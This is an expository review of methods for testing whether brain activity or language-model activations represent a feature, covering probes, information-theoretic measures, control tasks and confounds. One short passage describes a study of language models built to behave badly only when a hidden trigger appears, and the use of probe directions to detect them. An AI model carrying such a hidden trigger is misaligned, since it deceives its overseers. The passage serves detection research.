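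People reported more confidence when the uncertainty calculated from their visual cortex was lower. Walker and colleagues consider this a stricter test than a search across brain regions, because one calculated quantity had to match the reports, whereas a search succeeds if any of many regions does. The model learned from the orientations and never from the confidence ratings, so the fitting could not have produced the match. The average response of the same visual areas was unrelated to confidence (correlation 0.006), so a researcher who looked only at overall activity would have missed the signal.

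The effects were small, though. The calculated uncertainty was higher for slanted stripes, as it should be, but the correlation was only 0.025. Much of the earlier work of this kind also relied on spontaneous changes in uncertainty. *Contrast-related uncertainty is represented probabilistically in visual cortical activity* instead varied the contrast of the stripes. The uncertainty calculated from the visual cortex rose as contrast fell, and it predicted behaviour.

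Code-driven studies apply a stricter test than correlational studies but need stronger assumptions. If the visual cortex does not encode orientation as the model assumes, the calculated uncertainty may be about something else. The method also finds uncertainty only where the brain represents the feature itself, so it would miss a region that represented only uncertainty. Correlational studies can find such a region, but most of them assume that activity rises or falls steadily with the quantity of interest. *A non-monotonic code for event probability in the human brain* describes a case where this assumption fails. Parts of the parietal cortex encoded confidence in this steady way, but they encoded the probability of an event with activity that did not simply rise or fall with it. A search for steady changes could therefore miss the probability signal.

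The choice of approach also affects where in the brain researchers find uncertainty represented. According to Walker and colleagues, code-driven studies more often find it in sensory areas, and correlational studies more often in regions closer to decisions, such as the prefrontal cortex. Koblinger, Fiser and Lengyel (2021) wrote in *Representations of uncertainty* that it was unknown whether the brain represents uncertainty only when it makes decisions or throughout perception. The existing results can't settle this by themselves, because each method is best suited to finding one of the two answers. One option is to combine the methods, as Geurts and colleagues did when they also searched the rest of the brain for activity that followed the uncertainty calculated from the visual cortex. They found such activity in several regions, including the prefrontal cortex.

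### Dataset labels are proxies too

AI researchers usually train a probe on labelled examples, and the labels are proxies for the feature. Suppose a researcher claims that some activations represent whether a language model holds a statement to be true, and trains a probe on statements that annotators have marked as true or false. The labels record the annotators' judgments, which may differ from what the model holds to be true.

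A probe that agrees more often with the annotators' labels can be a worse readout of what a model represents as true. If a model represents 100 of 1,000 statements as having the opposite truth value to their labels, a perfect readout of the model would agree with the labels on the other 900 and score 90%. A probe that scores 97% disagrees with the labels on only 30 statements, so it must differ from the model on at least 70. It may still be a better guide than the perfect readout to which statements are actually true.

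The obvious alternative to an outside label is to ask the model, but its answer is a behavioural proxy, and the model may repeat a popular mistake or answer in the voice of a character. The two confidence studies described earlier differ in the same way. Kazei's probe predicted whether an answer was correct, as judged by an outside marker, while the probe in the study by Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues predicted the model's stated confidence, and neither quantity is the model's uncertainty. The most informative examples are those where the outside label and the model's answer disagree, because a probe can match only one of them.

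### Which changes of coordinates are mere redescription

Anyone making a claim about a network also has to specify which properties of the activations it concerns. A list of activations is a point in a space with one axis for each activation. Many researchers think that networks represent features as directions in this space, which they call the linear representation hypothesis. But the axes are partly arbitrary. In a simple network, doubling one activation and halving the weights applied to it would leave every output unchanged.

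Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that the hypothesis is really a family of claims, and that each has to state which changes of coordinates count as mere redescription. Mathematicians call a set of changes that one can combine and undo a group, which explains the title. The more changes count as redescription, the fewer properties belong to the representation itself:

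| What counts as redescription | What stays the same | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| Any shift, stretch or skew that can be undone | Whether a linear probe can read the feature; how many dimensions the feature occupies | Angles and lengths |
| Only shifts, rotations, reflections and uniform scaling | The above, and angles | Lengths |
| Only shifts, rotations and reflections | The above, and lengths | The individual coordinates |

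This matters in practice because researchers often compare a probe with a steering vector, the list of numbers they add to the activations. Suppose both are (1, 1), so they point the same way and the cosine between them is 1. If the first coordinate of every activation doubles, the steering vector becomes (2, 1), and the probe's weights must become (0.5, 1) to give the same scores as before. The cosine drops to 0.8, although the model's behaviour has not changed.

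The main example in Yao and colleagues is a 2024 study by Arditi and colleagues of how chatbots refuse requests. Arditi and colleagues subtracted the average activations on one set of prompts from the average on another. They added this difference to the activations, an operation in which its size matters because doubling the difference doubles the change. They also removed the component of the activations along the difference's direction, which gives the same result whatever the difference's size. Both interventions worked, and Arditi and colleagues took both as evidence for a single refusal direction. Yao and colleagues accept each operation as valid, but they object that the first result concerns a displacement of a certain size and the second concerns a line, so the claim of a single refusal direction is stronger than either result establishes.

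It also matters where in the network a researcher reads the activations. In the attention step, a network multiplies a list of numbers called a query by another called a key to determine how much one position draws on another. Doubling the first number in every query and halving it in every key leaves all of these products unchanged, but it can change the angles between keys. For example, the keys (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, but they become (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1), which have a cosine of −0.6. In ordinary attention, the angles between keys can therefore change without affecting what the network computes. The same change has no effect on the main activations that pass from layer to layer. A description of the internal state should therefore name the component as well as the layer and the token position.

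One objection is that training produces a particular set of weights, whose angles are facts about the network people actually use. Yao and colleagues agree, but say that generalising from these angles requires showing that they recur when the network is trained again. Their argument is mathematical and does not cast doubt on the refusal experiments. It applies most strongly to claims that rely on angles or lengths. The claim that activations carry information about a feature is unaffected, because mutual information does not change under any reversible redescription.

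### A template for a testable claim

A testable claim has roughly this form: when a system does task T, its internal state r represents feature s, as measured by proxy p, and does not merely track rival feature n; result q would count against this. A new study of the visual cortex might fill in the form as follows.

| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| System and task | Adults judging the orientation of low-contrast stripes |
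| Feature of interest | Their uncertainty about the orientation, as a standard deviation in degrees |
| Internal state | The pattern of fMRI activity that the stripes evoke in the early visual cortex, read through a fitted model of orientation |
| Proxy | Confidence ratings, with contrast as a second check |
| Rival features | Orientation, contrast, attention |
| Mere redescription | Rescaling the signal of any voxel, because the refitted model gives the same uncertainty |
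| Places searched | One, chosen in advance |
| Result that would count against it | On trials with the same orientation and contrast, the calculated uncertainty does not predict the ratings, even though the model recovers the orientation well |

The last condition makes a negative result harder to dismiss. If the model failed to predict confidence and also failed to recover the orientation, the researcher could blame the model or the scanner. In the study by Geurts and colleagues, the correlation between the recovered and the true orientation was 0.60, so a failure to predict confidence would have been hard to blame on either.

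## Testing sensitivity: can the feature be read from the internal state?

Researchers usually test sensitivity by fitting a decoder, a model that predicts the feature from the internal state, and checking how well it predicts on new examples. AI researchers call the decoder a probe.

### From recordings to a score

For the apples, the procedure has four steps:

1. Show the participant many apples, and label each brain response with the ripeness of the apple.
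2. Fit a decoder to some of the labelled responses.
3. Use the decoder to predict ripeness from the remaining responses.
4. Compare its score with what guessing would achieve.

The third step matters because a decoder with enough adjustable weights can fit any set of labels. Each of Kazei's 784 questions produced 2,048 activations per layer at the last token. A linear decoder, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, can almost always separate 784 points in 2,048 dimensions, even if the labels are random. In that case, it would be right about every question in the fitting set but no better than chance on new ones.

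The held-out examples also have to be independent of the others. Neighbouring fMRI trials share slow drifts in the signal, and two prompts built from one template share most of their words. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, used separate templates for fitting, choosing settings and testing. Their prompts to Pythia-1.4B, a small open language model, gave a task to each of six entities, added distracting text, and then asked for one entity's task. They also discarded an older analysis that had picked the best layer by its test score, which makes that layer look better than it is.

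The right baseline for "chance" is often higher than the accuracy of blind guessing. That experiment had 25 possible tasks, so a blind guess would be right 4% of the time. But a probe that had detected only which six tasks the prompt mentioned would be right 16.7% of the time, and Ravulapalli and Chadha treat this as their main baseline. Uneven labels cause a similar problem, because a decoder can score well by always giving the most common answer. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) therefore uses balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates for each label, which is 50% for any constant answer to a two-way question.

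### Estimating sensitivity from log loss

Most decoders give a probability for each value of the feature, and accuracy ignores how high that probability was. Log loss takes it into account. If the decoder gave the true value a probability of p, its loss on that example is log₂(1/p) bits. A decoder whose probabilities match the real ones has an average loss of H(s|r), the uncertainty about the feature that remains for someone who knows the internal state. Pohl and colleagues use this to estimate sensitivity:

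estimated sensitivity = (H(s) − average log loss) / H(s)

Response B from the apple experiment matched ripeness on 90% of trials and had a sensitivity of 0.53 with balanced apples. Suppose that four decoders all call an apple ripe when B is high and unripe when B is low, and differ only in the probability they attach to that answer:

| Probability attached to the answer | Accuracy | Average log loss | Estimated sensitivity |
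|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0.469 bits | 0.53 |
| 70% | 90% | 0.637 bits | 0.36 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.677 bits | 0.32 |
| 99.99% | 90% | 1.329 bits | −0.33 |

Only the first decoder estimates the sensitivity correctly. The last two are overconfident and are heavily penalized on the 10% of trials where they are wrong.

None of the four overestimates the sensitivity, and this holds in general. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) shows that the average log loss equals H(s|r) plus a penalty for the mismatch between the decoder's probabilities and the real ones. This penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative. For the decoder that assigns 99%, it is 0.677 − 0.469 = 0.208 bits.

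A decoder's score gives a lower bound on sensitivity, unless the test set is so small that the score could be luck. If even a crude decoder reliably beats chance, the internal state carries information about the feature. If the score is low, the information may be missing, or the decoder may have failed to extract it. A decoder can fail because it had too few training examples, because those examples were unlike the ones in the test, or because it was too simple for the relationship or so flexible that it fitted noise.

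### Why a higher score need not mean greater sensitivity

Comparing a system's sensitivity to two features means comparing two lower bounds, and one may be much further below the truth than the other. Suppose a researcher records two neurons, each active on half of the trials and independent of the other. The apple is ripe whenever exactly one of them is active. The pair determines ripeness completely, so the true sensitivity is 1. But a linear decoder can only use a weighted sum of its inputs, which can't separate "exactly one" from "both or neither", so its estimate is 0. If the first neuron also matches the apple's size on 80% of trials, the same decoder finds a sensitivity to size of 0.28. The researcher would wrongly conclude that the neurons carry more information about size than about ripeness.

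Pimentel and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared two internal states instead of two features. They estimated how much information about a word's part of speech (noun, verb and so on) is in BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, and in fastText, which gives a word the same list of numbers in every sentence. In English, part of speech had an entropy of 3.61 bits. The BERT probe left 0.23 bits of uncertainty and the fastText probe left 0.39, so the estimated sensitivities are 0.94 and 0.89. But in Basque, the BERT probe left 0.36 bits and the fastText probe left 0.29.

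The Basque result can't reflect the true amounts of information. BERT's activations almost certainly identify the word, and the word determines its fastText numbers, so the activations contain all the information that fastText does. The Basque BERT probe must have missed more of the information available to it than the fastText probe did. BERT scored higher in only five of the 11 languages. According to *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020), the error in such a comparison is the difference between the two probes' shortfalls, so it is small when both probes fit about equally well. Researchers can reduce the problem by trying many decoders for each feature and keeping the best on a validation set. Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 for each estimate and still got negative differences.

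### Other tools and their blind spots

The correlation coefficient is the most familiar measure of how two variables relate. If the response changes linearly with the feature and the noise follows a bell curve, a correlation of ρ corresponds to ½ log₂(1/(1 − ρ²)) bits of mutual information, which is 0.32 bits for ρ = 0.6. Without those assumptions, a low correlation doesn't rule out a strong relationship, because the relationship may be U-shaped. Correlation is also the same whichever variable is used to predict the other, so it cannot distinguish sensitivity from specificity.

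Encoding models predict the internal state from the features, the reverse of what decoders do. The standard analysis of fMRI data is an encoding model. The log loss of an encoding model again gives a lower-bound estimate, this time of specificity. Researchers more often report the share of variance that the model explains, because they can estimate it from less data. This measure captures only changes in the average state. If a neuron fires at the same average rate for ripe and unripe apples but more erratically for ripe ones, ripeness explains none of the variance, even though the firing carries information about it.

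An encoding model can also set an upper limit on how accurately a feature can be decoded. Suppose a neuron's average response rises by 2 spikes for each degree that a line tilts, with a standard deviation of 6 spikes. The Cramér–Rao bound then implies that no unbiased decoder can estimate the tilt from this neuron with a standard deviation below 6/2 = 3 degrees. If the encoding model is correct, this upper limit complements the lower bound on achievable accuracy that a decoder provides. Pohl and colleagues cite a study in which the smallest tilt that people could reliably detect matched the smallest that an encoding model of V1 could distinguish.

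Representational similarity analysis compares the responses to every pair of stimuli. With 30 ripe and 30 unripe apples, there are 1,770 pairs. Researchers usually measure the dissimilarity of each pair as 1 minus the correlation between the two patterns of activity across voxels or neurons. If the patterns differ more between a ripe and an unripe apple than between two ripe ones, the area is sensitive to ripeness. Researchers usually average repeated presentations of each stimulus first, which removes noise and so hides how specific the area is. The correlation also ignores the overall strength of a response. If every voxel responded exactly twice as strongly to one stimulus as to another, the measured dissimilarity would be 0.

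Kanwisher and colleagues compared average activity between conditions in their 1997 face study, so they would have detected such a difference. If the activity were independent of what people saw, the averages would be the same, so a real difference means that sensitivity is above 0. Statistical significance does not show how far above, because it depends on the number of trials as well as the size of the effect. For example, a decoder that is right on 52% of 10,000 balanced trials is four standard deviations above chance, but each answer carries only about 0.001 bits of information.

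Kanwisher and colleagues also avoided a common error by using one comparison to locate the patch in each person and separate comparisons to test it. Among thousands of voxels, some will respond more to faces in one set of scans by chance, so a researcher who selects those voxels and reports their preference in the same scans will exaggerate it. However, comparing averages misses information spread over a pattern of voxels. If half of the voxels in a patch respond more to faces and half respond less by the same amount, the patch's average does not change, but a decoder that used all of the voxels would succeed.

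Adaptation is a less direct test of sensitivity. Neurons that are sensitive to a feature usually respond less as it repeats, and recover when it changes. If an area's response to a run of ripe apples fades and then rebounds when an unripe one appears, the area is probably sensitive to ripeness. In the lateral occipital complex, an area involved in recognising objects, changes in lighting or viewpoint disrupted adaptation more than changes in an object's position or size did. A rebound can also begin in an earlier area that sends signals to the one under study, or come from the surprise of seeing something new.

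### Powerful decoders and simple ones

Pohl and colleagues distinguish two reasons for fitting a decoder. One is to measure how much information is present, which requires the most powerful decoder the data can support, because it gives the tightest lower bound on that amount. The other is to find out what later processing could read. For this, a researcher may prefer a linear decoder, because a single neuron or layer downstream could do the same calculation.

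AI researchers argued over this choice in 2019 and 2020. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, worried that a powerful probe might do well because it had learned the task itself, not because the network's activations encoded the answer. They proposed a control task to measure this. For each word in the vocabulary, they picked a part of speech at random, so that every occurrence of "cat", say, might count as an adverb. Because these labels are unrelated to grammar, a probe can get them right only by recognising each word from its activations and memorising its label. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

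They tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and more than 20 on the random one. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may score well because each word's identity is easier to read from it.

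Pimentel and colleagues replied that learning the task and finding the information are the same thing, because a probe can perform a task on new examples only if its input contains the information needed. They concluded that researchers should always use the best probe they can find. They also objected to the control task because its ideal solution is a lookup table. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore favours those that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is a large part of knowing a language.

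They proposed removing information from the activations, rather than scrambling the labels, and measuring the loss. They did this by comparing BERT with fastText, which keeps the word but drops its context. The difference estimates how much information the context adds once the word is known, which is a conditional mutual information. For the grammatical relations between words, which depend more on context than parts of speech do, BERT gave at most 12% more information than fastText.

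*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a further problem with control tasks. Its method, which replaces the probe with a prompt to the model, scored 74.48% on random labels. This made it look like the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The random labels depend on the word's identity, which a language model certainly encodes, so a high control score may also come from the model, even though a low score is supposed to mean that a probe relies on the representation.

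Hewitt and Liang showed that the large probe can memorise words, but not that it did so on the real task. Pimentel and colleagues are right that any success on new examples requires information in the activations, but their argument also makes decoding much less interesting as evidence about a network.

### Why decodability is cheap

The reason is a theorem called the data processing inequality, which holds that processing a signal can preserve or destroy information about a feature but never add any. For a deterministic network with input x and internal state r, the proof takes two steps. The input fixes the internal state, so someone who knows x learns nothing more from r, and H(s|x,r) = H(s|x). Forgetting x can't reduce uncertainty, so H(s|r) is at least H(s|x,r). It follows that

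I(s;r) ≤ I(s;x)

A network's hidden states can't contain more information about a feature than its input does. If different sentences always produce different activations, as Pimentel and colleagues assume for BERT, the activations for a whole sentence carry exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence does. A perfect probe would then reveal a fact about the language and nothing about BERT. A network with random weights would pass the same test if it also kept its inputs distinct.

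The theorem also applies to brains, as long as the feature affects them only through the stimulus. A sophisticated decoder can read an object's category from early visual areas, whose neurons respond to small local elements of the image. Later areas, such as the inferotemporal cortex, cannot contain more of the stimulus's information about the category, but their responses are more specific to the category and change less with the object's orientation.

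The inequality applies even to features of the network itself. If a language model always picks the most probable token, the prompt determines the answer and whether it is right. An ideal decoder could predict the model's mistakes from the prompt alone, but it would in effect have to reproduce the model. A probe may read the same information from the activations with one weighted sum. When a probe on activations beats a text-only baseline, it is using information that was already in the text but is easier to extract from the activations.

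The inequality also applies to the step from the last activations to the answer. Ravulapalli and Chadha give the example of a model that scores two options. The first option always gets 0, and the second gets −1 when it is correct and −2 when it is wrong, so the model always picks the first. A probe of the model's activations could identify the correct answer to every question the model gets wrong, but this would not show that the model lost the information before its output, because the second option's score also reveals the correct answer.

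Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should study how easily a probe can extract a feature, but left open how to measure this. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers one measure, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who also has the activations. One version sends the labels in batches and refits the probe after each batch, so a probe that learns slowly needs more bits. Suppose there are 1,000 balanced binary labels, which would take 1,000 bits to send without the activations. If a probe trained on one set of activations is useless for the first 500 labels and then needs 0.1 bits per label, the total is 550 bits. If a probe trained on another set reaches the same performance after 50 labels, the total is 145 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, but the feature is far easier to learn from the second set of activations.

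### How researchers check probes now

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on the internals of neural networks. They recommend reporting control tasks, using the least powerful probe that will do, showing results for every layer instead of only the best, and repeating the analysis with different random seeds and data splits. They see probes mainly as a source of hypotheses to test with causal experiments.

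Some studies use several probes of different power instead of choosing one. Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues (2021), in *Does My Representation Capture X?*, described software that fits probes of many sizes and plots accuracy and selectivity against size. They advise trusting a difference between representations when it holds across all sizes. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) applies the idea to models that control robots, widening the probe step by step and checking whether performance improves more on the true labels than on shuffled ones.

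Researchers have also made control tasks more specific to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a written-out chain of reasoning would recover the right answer when copied into another run. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting where a state came from. One control gave all the states at each position the same random label, which a probe can learn only from position. Another shuffled the true labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Position alone therefore does not explain their success, though another shortcut might.

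*Refit the Probe* (2026) used a similar control for networks that track a changing state. The control swapped whole sequences of labels between examples, which preserves any pattern that depends on position. On a task based on the rearrangements of three objects, the control probes averaged between 0.1747 and 0.1788, close to the baseline of 0.1771, while the real probe for a transformer reached 0.9383.

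Other comparisons replace the network. *Prompting Underestimates LLM Capability for Time Series Classification* (2026) fits the same probes to a model with random weights and uses their score as the baseline. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* fits a classifier to short strings of characters from the text, without a language model. The data processing inequality makes these baselines more informative than blind guessing, since a probe on any network that preserves its input would beat it.

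Some recent probes barely depend on fitting. The researcher takes a difference between average activations, like the ones used for steering, and applies it unchanged to other data. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) points out that the power of the probe is then no longer the main concern, so shuffled labels are not the only possible control. In a 2024 case described by Barez and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues studied language models that behaved badly only when a hidden trigger appeared. They built a direction from prompts in which the model answered "yes" or "no" to whether it was doing something dangerous. The direction separated triggered from ordinary inputs almost perfectly, although the prompts contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour. But the two groups of activations were so far apart that many directions would have separated them, so the result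 doesn't show that this direction represents danger.

### Information that only the experimenter can use

The philosophers J. Brendan Ritchie, David Kaplan and Colin Klein raised a similar worry about brains in *Decoding the Brain* (2019). They argued that decoding a feature from brain activity is not good evidence that the brain represents it, because the decoder may use information that the brain cannot. In an fMRI study, the decoder receives the values of hundreds or thousands of voxels at once, along with the correct answers for its training trials. No neuron receives blood-oxygen levels as input, and there may be no neuron whose connections combine the activity as the decoder does.

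One reply is to allow only linear decoders. A neuron roughly adds up weighted inputs, so it could perform the same calculation as a linear decoder. This makes the inference more plausible but doesn't establish it, because the researcher fits the decoder's weights and there may be no neuron with similar ones. The restriction can also be too strict, since several stages of neurons can extract what a single weighted sum cannot. The reply works better for artificial networks. The next layer of a language model multiplies the activations by weights, so a linear probe of its input computes something that the layer could compute almost directly, though the trained weights may not do so.

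Another reply, which Ritchie and colleagues also favour, is to connect the decoder to behaviour. If the decoder performs poorly on the same trials on which people respond slowly or make mistakes, it is more likely to have found information that the brain uses. Pohl and colleagues' framework accommodates the objection by treating successful decoding as evidence only for sensitivity. Showing that the brain uses the information requires the evidence on functionality discussed in a later section.

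### When a decoder finds nothing

A failed decoder is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a lower bound of 0 is compatible with any true sensitivity. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that a failed linear probe shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at that point in the network. Barez and colleagues consider it an inappropriate use of probing to conclude from low probe accuracy that a network does not encode a property. In brains, the recording may also be too coarse. If neurons that prefer ripe apples and neurons that prefer unripe ones are evenly mixed within every voxel, fMRI may show the same response to both kinds of apple.

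Many failures to decode a feature are due to a lack of data. Suppose a decoder's true accuracy is 60% on a balanced two-way question, and the researcher counts it as successful only if guessing would have less than a 5% chance of doing as well. With 40 test trials, the decoder has to get at least 26 right, which it will do in only about 32% of experiments. With 200 trials, it has to get at least 113 right, which it will do in about 86% of experiments. A null result from the smaller experiment is therefore very weak evidence that the feature can't be read from the internal state.

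Reporting the range of accuracies consistent with the data is more informative. If a decoder gets 104 of 200 trials right, its true accuracy is probably between 45% and 59%. An accuracy of 70% is therefore very unlikely for that decoder, but a better one might reach it.

A positive control checks whether the method could have found the information if it were there. The researcher applies the same procedure to a feature that the internal state is known to carry, or adds an artificial signal of known size to the recordings and tries to recover it. The control should be about as hard as the real test. Success on a much easier one, such as decoding whether the lights were on, is weak evidence that the method could detect ripeness.

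*Refit the Probe* reports that a linear probe scored 0.961 on a transformer trained with one kind of target and 0.560 on a transformer trained with another. The high score on the first network shows that the procedure can work. A probe with a hidden layer scored 0.969 on the first network and 0.525 on the second, so the restriction to linear probes did not cause the low score on the second.

Ravulapalli and Chadha's comparison shows how a null result can remain ambiguous. They tested whether Pythia loses information about the right answer between its final activations and its logits. At the end of training, decoders of the activations and the logits did about equally well on the 193 test questions that the model got wrong. The difference in log loss was −0.007 (95% interval −0.179 to 0.162), which is consistent with no loss of information. But early in training, the logit decoder beat the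 activation decoder by 1.811, even though the activations determine the logits and so contain at least as much information. With only 20 training examples for each answer, the activation decoder had performed far worse than the activations allowed, and it may have done so at the end of training as well.

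## Testing conditional specificity: does the signal survive when confounds are held fixed?

A decoder may beat chance only because the internal state tracks a rival feature. To test for this, experiments check whether the internal state (r) still varies with the feature of interest (s) when the rival feature (n) is held fixed, which means I(s;r|n) is above 0. Most experiments do only this test and do not calculate conditional specificity itself.

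### Four ways to remove a confound

Suppose again that a researcher has 100 apples: 45 ripe and red, 45 unripe and green, 5 ripe and green, and 5 unripe and red.

The simplest way to remove colour as a confound is to hold it constant, for example by showing only green apples. Colour then can't explain any difference between the responses to ripe and unripe apples. However, only 5 of the 50 green apples are ripe, and a result for green apples may not apply to red ones. Pohl and colleagues warn that a constrained experiment can hide a dependence that exists in natural conditions, or reveal one that occurs only in the laboratory. Holding a confound constant is also useless if it is the only thing that makes the feature of interest vary. For example, if contrast alone determines how uncertain people are about the tilt of some stripes, their uncertainty won't vary when contrast is held constant.

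A second option is to vary colour and ripeness independently, with 25 apples for each combination. This keeps both colours in the experiment and shows whether the effect of ripeness differs between them. However, the researcher has to find many unusual apples, and the number of combinations grows quickly as features are added. One feature of interest and five rivals, each with two values, make 64 combinations.

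Matching uses the apples already available. The researcher pairs ripe apples with unripe ones of the same colour and compares the responses within each pair. The original 100 apples yield only 10 such pairs, so 80 apples go unused. Matching also controls only for the matched properties. If apples that are red while unripe tend to belong to one variety, the members of a red pair may differ in variety as well as ripeness.

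Regression keeps all 100 apples. The researcher fits a model that predicts the response from colour, then tests whether adding ripeness improves the prediction. Because colour and ripeness have a correlation of 0.8 in this sample, the estimated effect of ripeness has 1/(1 − 0.8²), or about 2.8, times the variance it would have if they were independent. The researcher therefore needs about 2.8 times as many trials to get the same precision.

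Regression also removes a confound completely only if the model matches the shape of the confound's effect. Suppose that a response equals the square of an image's contrast, and an observer's uncertainty equals 1 divided by the contrast. For contrasts of 1, 2 and 3, the response is 1, 4 and 9, and the uncertainty is 1, 0.5 and 0.33. Regressing each on contrast with a straight line leaves residuals of 0.33, −0.67 and 0.33 for the response, and 0.06, −0.11 and 0.06 for the uncertainty. These residuals are perfectly correlated, so the response seems to follow uncertainty even though it depends only on contrast. Treating the three contrasts as separate categories would avoid the mistake, because the response does not vary within any of them.

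### Confounds that researchers measure inaccurately

Statistical control adjusts for the recorded values of a confound, which may differ from the true values. Suppose an assistant records the colour of each apple and gets 20% of them wrong. Response A, from the earlier example, follows colour with 10% error and ignores ripeness, so its true conditional specificity to ripeness is 0.

Among the apples that the assistant recorded as red, 97% of the ripe ones really are red, but 69% of the unripe ones are green apples with the wrong label, because most unripe apples are green. A is therefore high for 88% of the ripe apples and only 35% of the unripe ones. The researcher would calculate a conditional specificity of 0.23, not far below the 0.31 that response B, which does follow ripeness, scored with accurate colours. If the assistant mislabelled only 5% of the apples, A would still score 0.06.

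Collecting more apples doesn't remove the false effect, which stays the same size and becomes more statistically significant. Recording colour more accurately helps. So does using 25 apples of each type, because A then carries no information about ripeness, whatever colours the assistant writes down.

### Attention and other confounds inside the system

Attention is harder to rule out as a confound than any feature of the stimulus, because an experimenter can set an image's contrast but not the viewer's attention.

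Researchers can partly solve this problem by showing the same image many times, which holds all of its features fixed. In code-driven studies, they can then test whether the uncertainty they calculate from brain activity still predicts what the person does. If it does, the image's features can't explain the relationship. Walker and colleagues consider this an elegant test, but note that attention could still be a confound. When a person's attention lapses, activity in the visual cortex may become noisier and the person may hesitate more. The calculated uncertainty would then predict the hesitation even if no later process used it.

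Researchers can try to correct for attention with a stand-in such as reaction time, but a stand-in is an inaccurate measure, like the assistant's colour labels. Uncertainty often slows people's responses too, so removing everything that reaction time explains may also remove the signal the researcher is looking for.

Language models compute many quantities on the way to an answer, so confounds can arise even though the models do not get tired or distracted. For example, the answer a model is about to give can confound a test for anything else related to the choice.

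### Changing uncertainty in two ways

A researcher who can change uncertainty in two ways can hold each fixed in turn. Walker and colleagues give two examples of this.

The first is *Uncertainty leads to persistent effects on reach representations in dorsal premotor cortex* (2016), in which Dekleva, Ramkumar and colleagues trained two monkeys to reach for hidden targets by moving a robotic handle. The monkeys saw five or ten lines scattered around the target's direction, with low scatter on some trials and high scatter on others. They could also use experience, because the targets in a session clustered around one direction. When the lines were more scattered, the monkeys generally relied less on them and reached closer to the usual direction.

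Electrodes recorded neurons in the dorsal premotor cortex, an area involved in planning movements, and in the primary motor cortex. Each neuron had a preferred direction, the reach direction for which it was most active. On trials with high scatter, premotor neurons that preferred the direction opposite to the reach became more active, while those that preferred the reach direction changed little. The primary motor cortex showed almost no such effect.

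The premotor neurons might have been responding to the messier picture rather than to uncertainty. To test this, Dekleva and colleagues ran three sessions with one monkey in which half of the high-scatter trials included an extra line, in a different colour, at the target's true location. The picture was almost the same, but the monkey had no reason to be uncertain and learned to follow the extra line. The neurons that preferred the opposite direction were more active on the uncertain trials. The effect also remained when the researchers resampled trials to reverse the small differences in reaction time and speed between conditions.

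The team also tested whether the neural activity reflected how much weight the monkeys gave to the lines, rather than their uncertainty. Across sessions, the change in activity correlated with the change in the monkeys' uncertainty, which the team measured by how much the reaches varied around their predicted directions. When the team chose sessions in which uncertainty and weighting were nearly unrelated, only uncertainty still correlated with the activity. For almost any random selection of sessions, uncertainty predicted the activity better than weighting did.

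Walker and colleagues summarise this study as showing that activity followed uncertainty when either the current cue or the history of cues was fixed. The evidence is stronger for a fixed history, because the distribution of targets stayed the same within a session while the scatter varied. The evidence for similar current cues comes mainly from correlations across sessions, which may have differed in other ways. One of the monkeys had only five sessions, which the team split into 11 blocks. Dekleva and colleagues interpret the activity as representing the whole range of possible reaches. On that reading, the neurons represent uncertainty only implicitly, through how widely the activity spreads across directions.

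The second example is a 2018 brain-imaging study by Dan Bang and Stephen Fleming, who varied uncertainty about moving dots. Bang, Kishida and colleagues (2020), in *Sub-second Dopamine and Serotonin Signaling in Human Striatum during Perceptual Decision-Making*, later used this approach with five patients during brain surgery. The patients watched a cloud of dots and judged whether its overall motion was clockwise or anticlockwise of a reference line. The experiment had two factors:

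- Coherence is the share of dots that move together. When it is low, the direction of motion is hard to see.
- Distance is the angle between the motion and the reference line. When it is small, the judgement is hard even if the direction is clear.

The researchers used all four combinations of high and low coherence and distance. High coherence and high distance each made patients more accurate, faster and more confident. When coherence is fixed and distance varies, a brain response that follows only coherence should stay the same, whereas one that follows confidence should still change.

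Walker and colleagues report that brain activity in the 2018 study continued to follow uncertainty when either factor was held fixed. *Private–public mappings in human prefrontal cortex* places this activity in the perigenual anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, and says the region tracks all the variables needed to form a sense of confidence. In a new experiment with 28 people, activity in the same region again followed coherence (p = 0.011). This result is weaker evidence than the earlier one because, as the paper notes, following coherence does not by itself show that an area represents private confidence.

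The surgery study has the same limitation. In three patients, serotonin in the caudate nucleus briefly rose when coherence was low and fell when it was high. The reference line had not yet appeared, so distance could not have caused the difference. But coherence was the only source of uncertainty at that point, so the serotonin signal could reflect either uncertainty or the strength of the motion.

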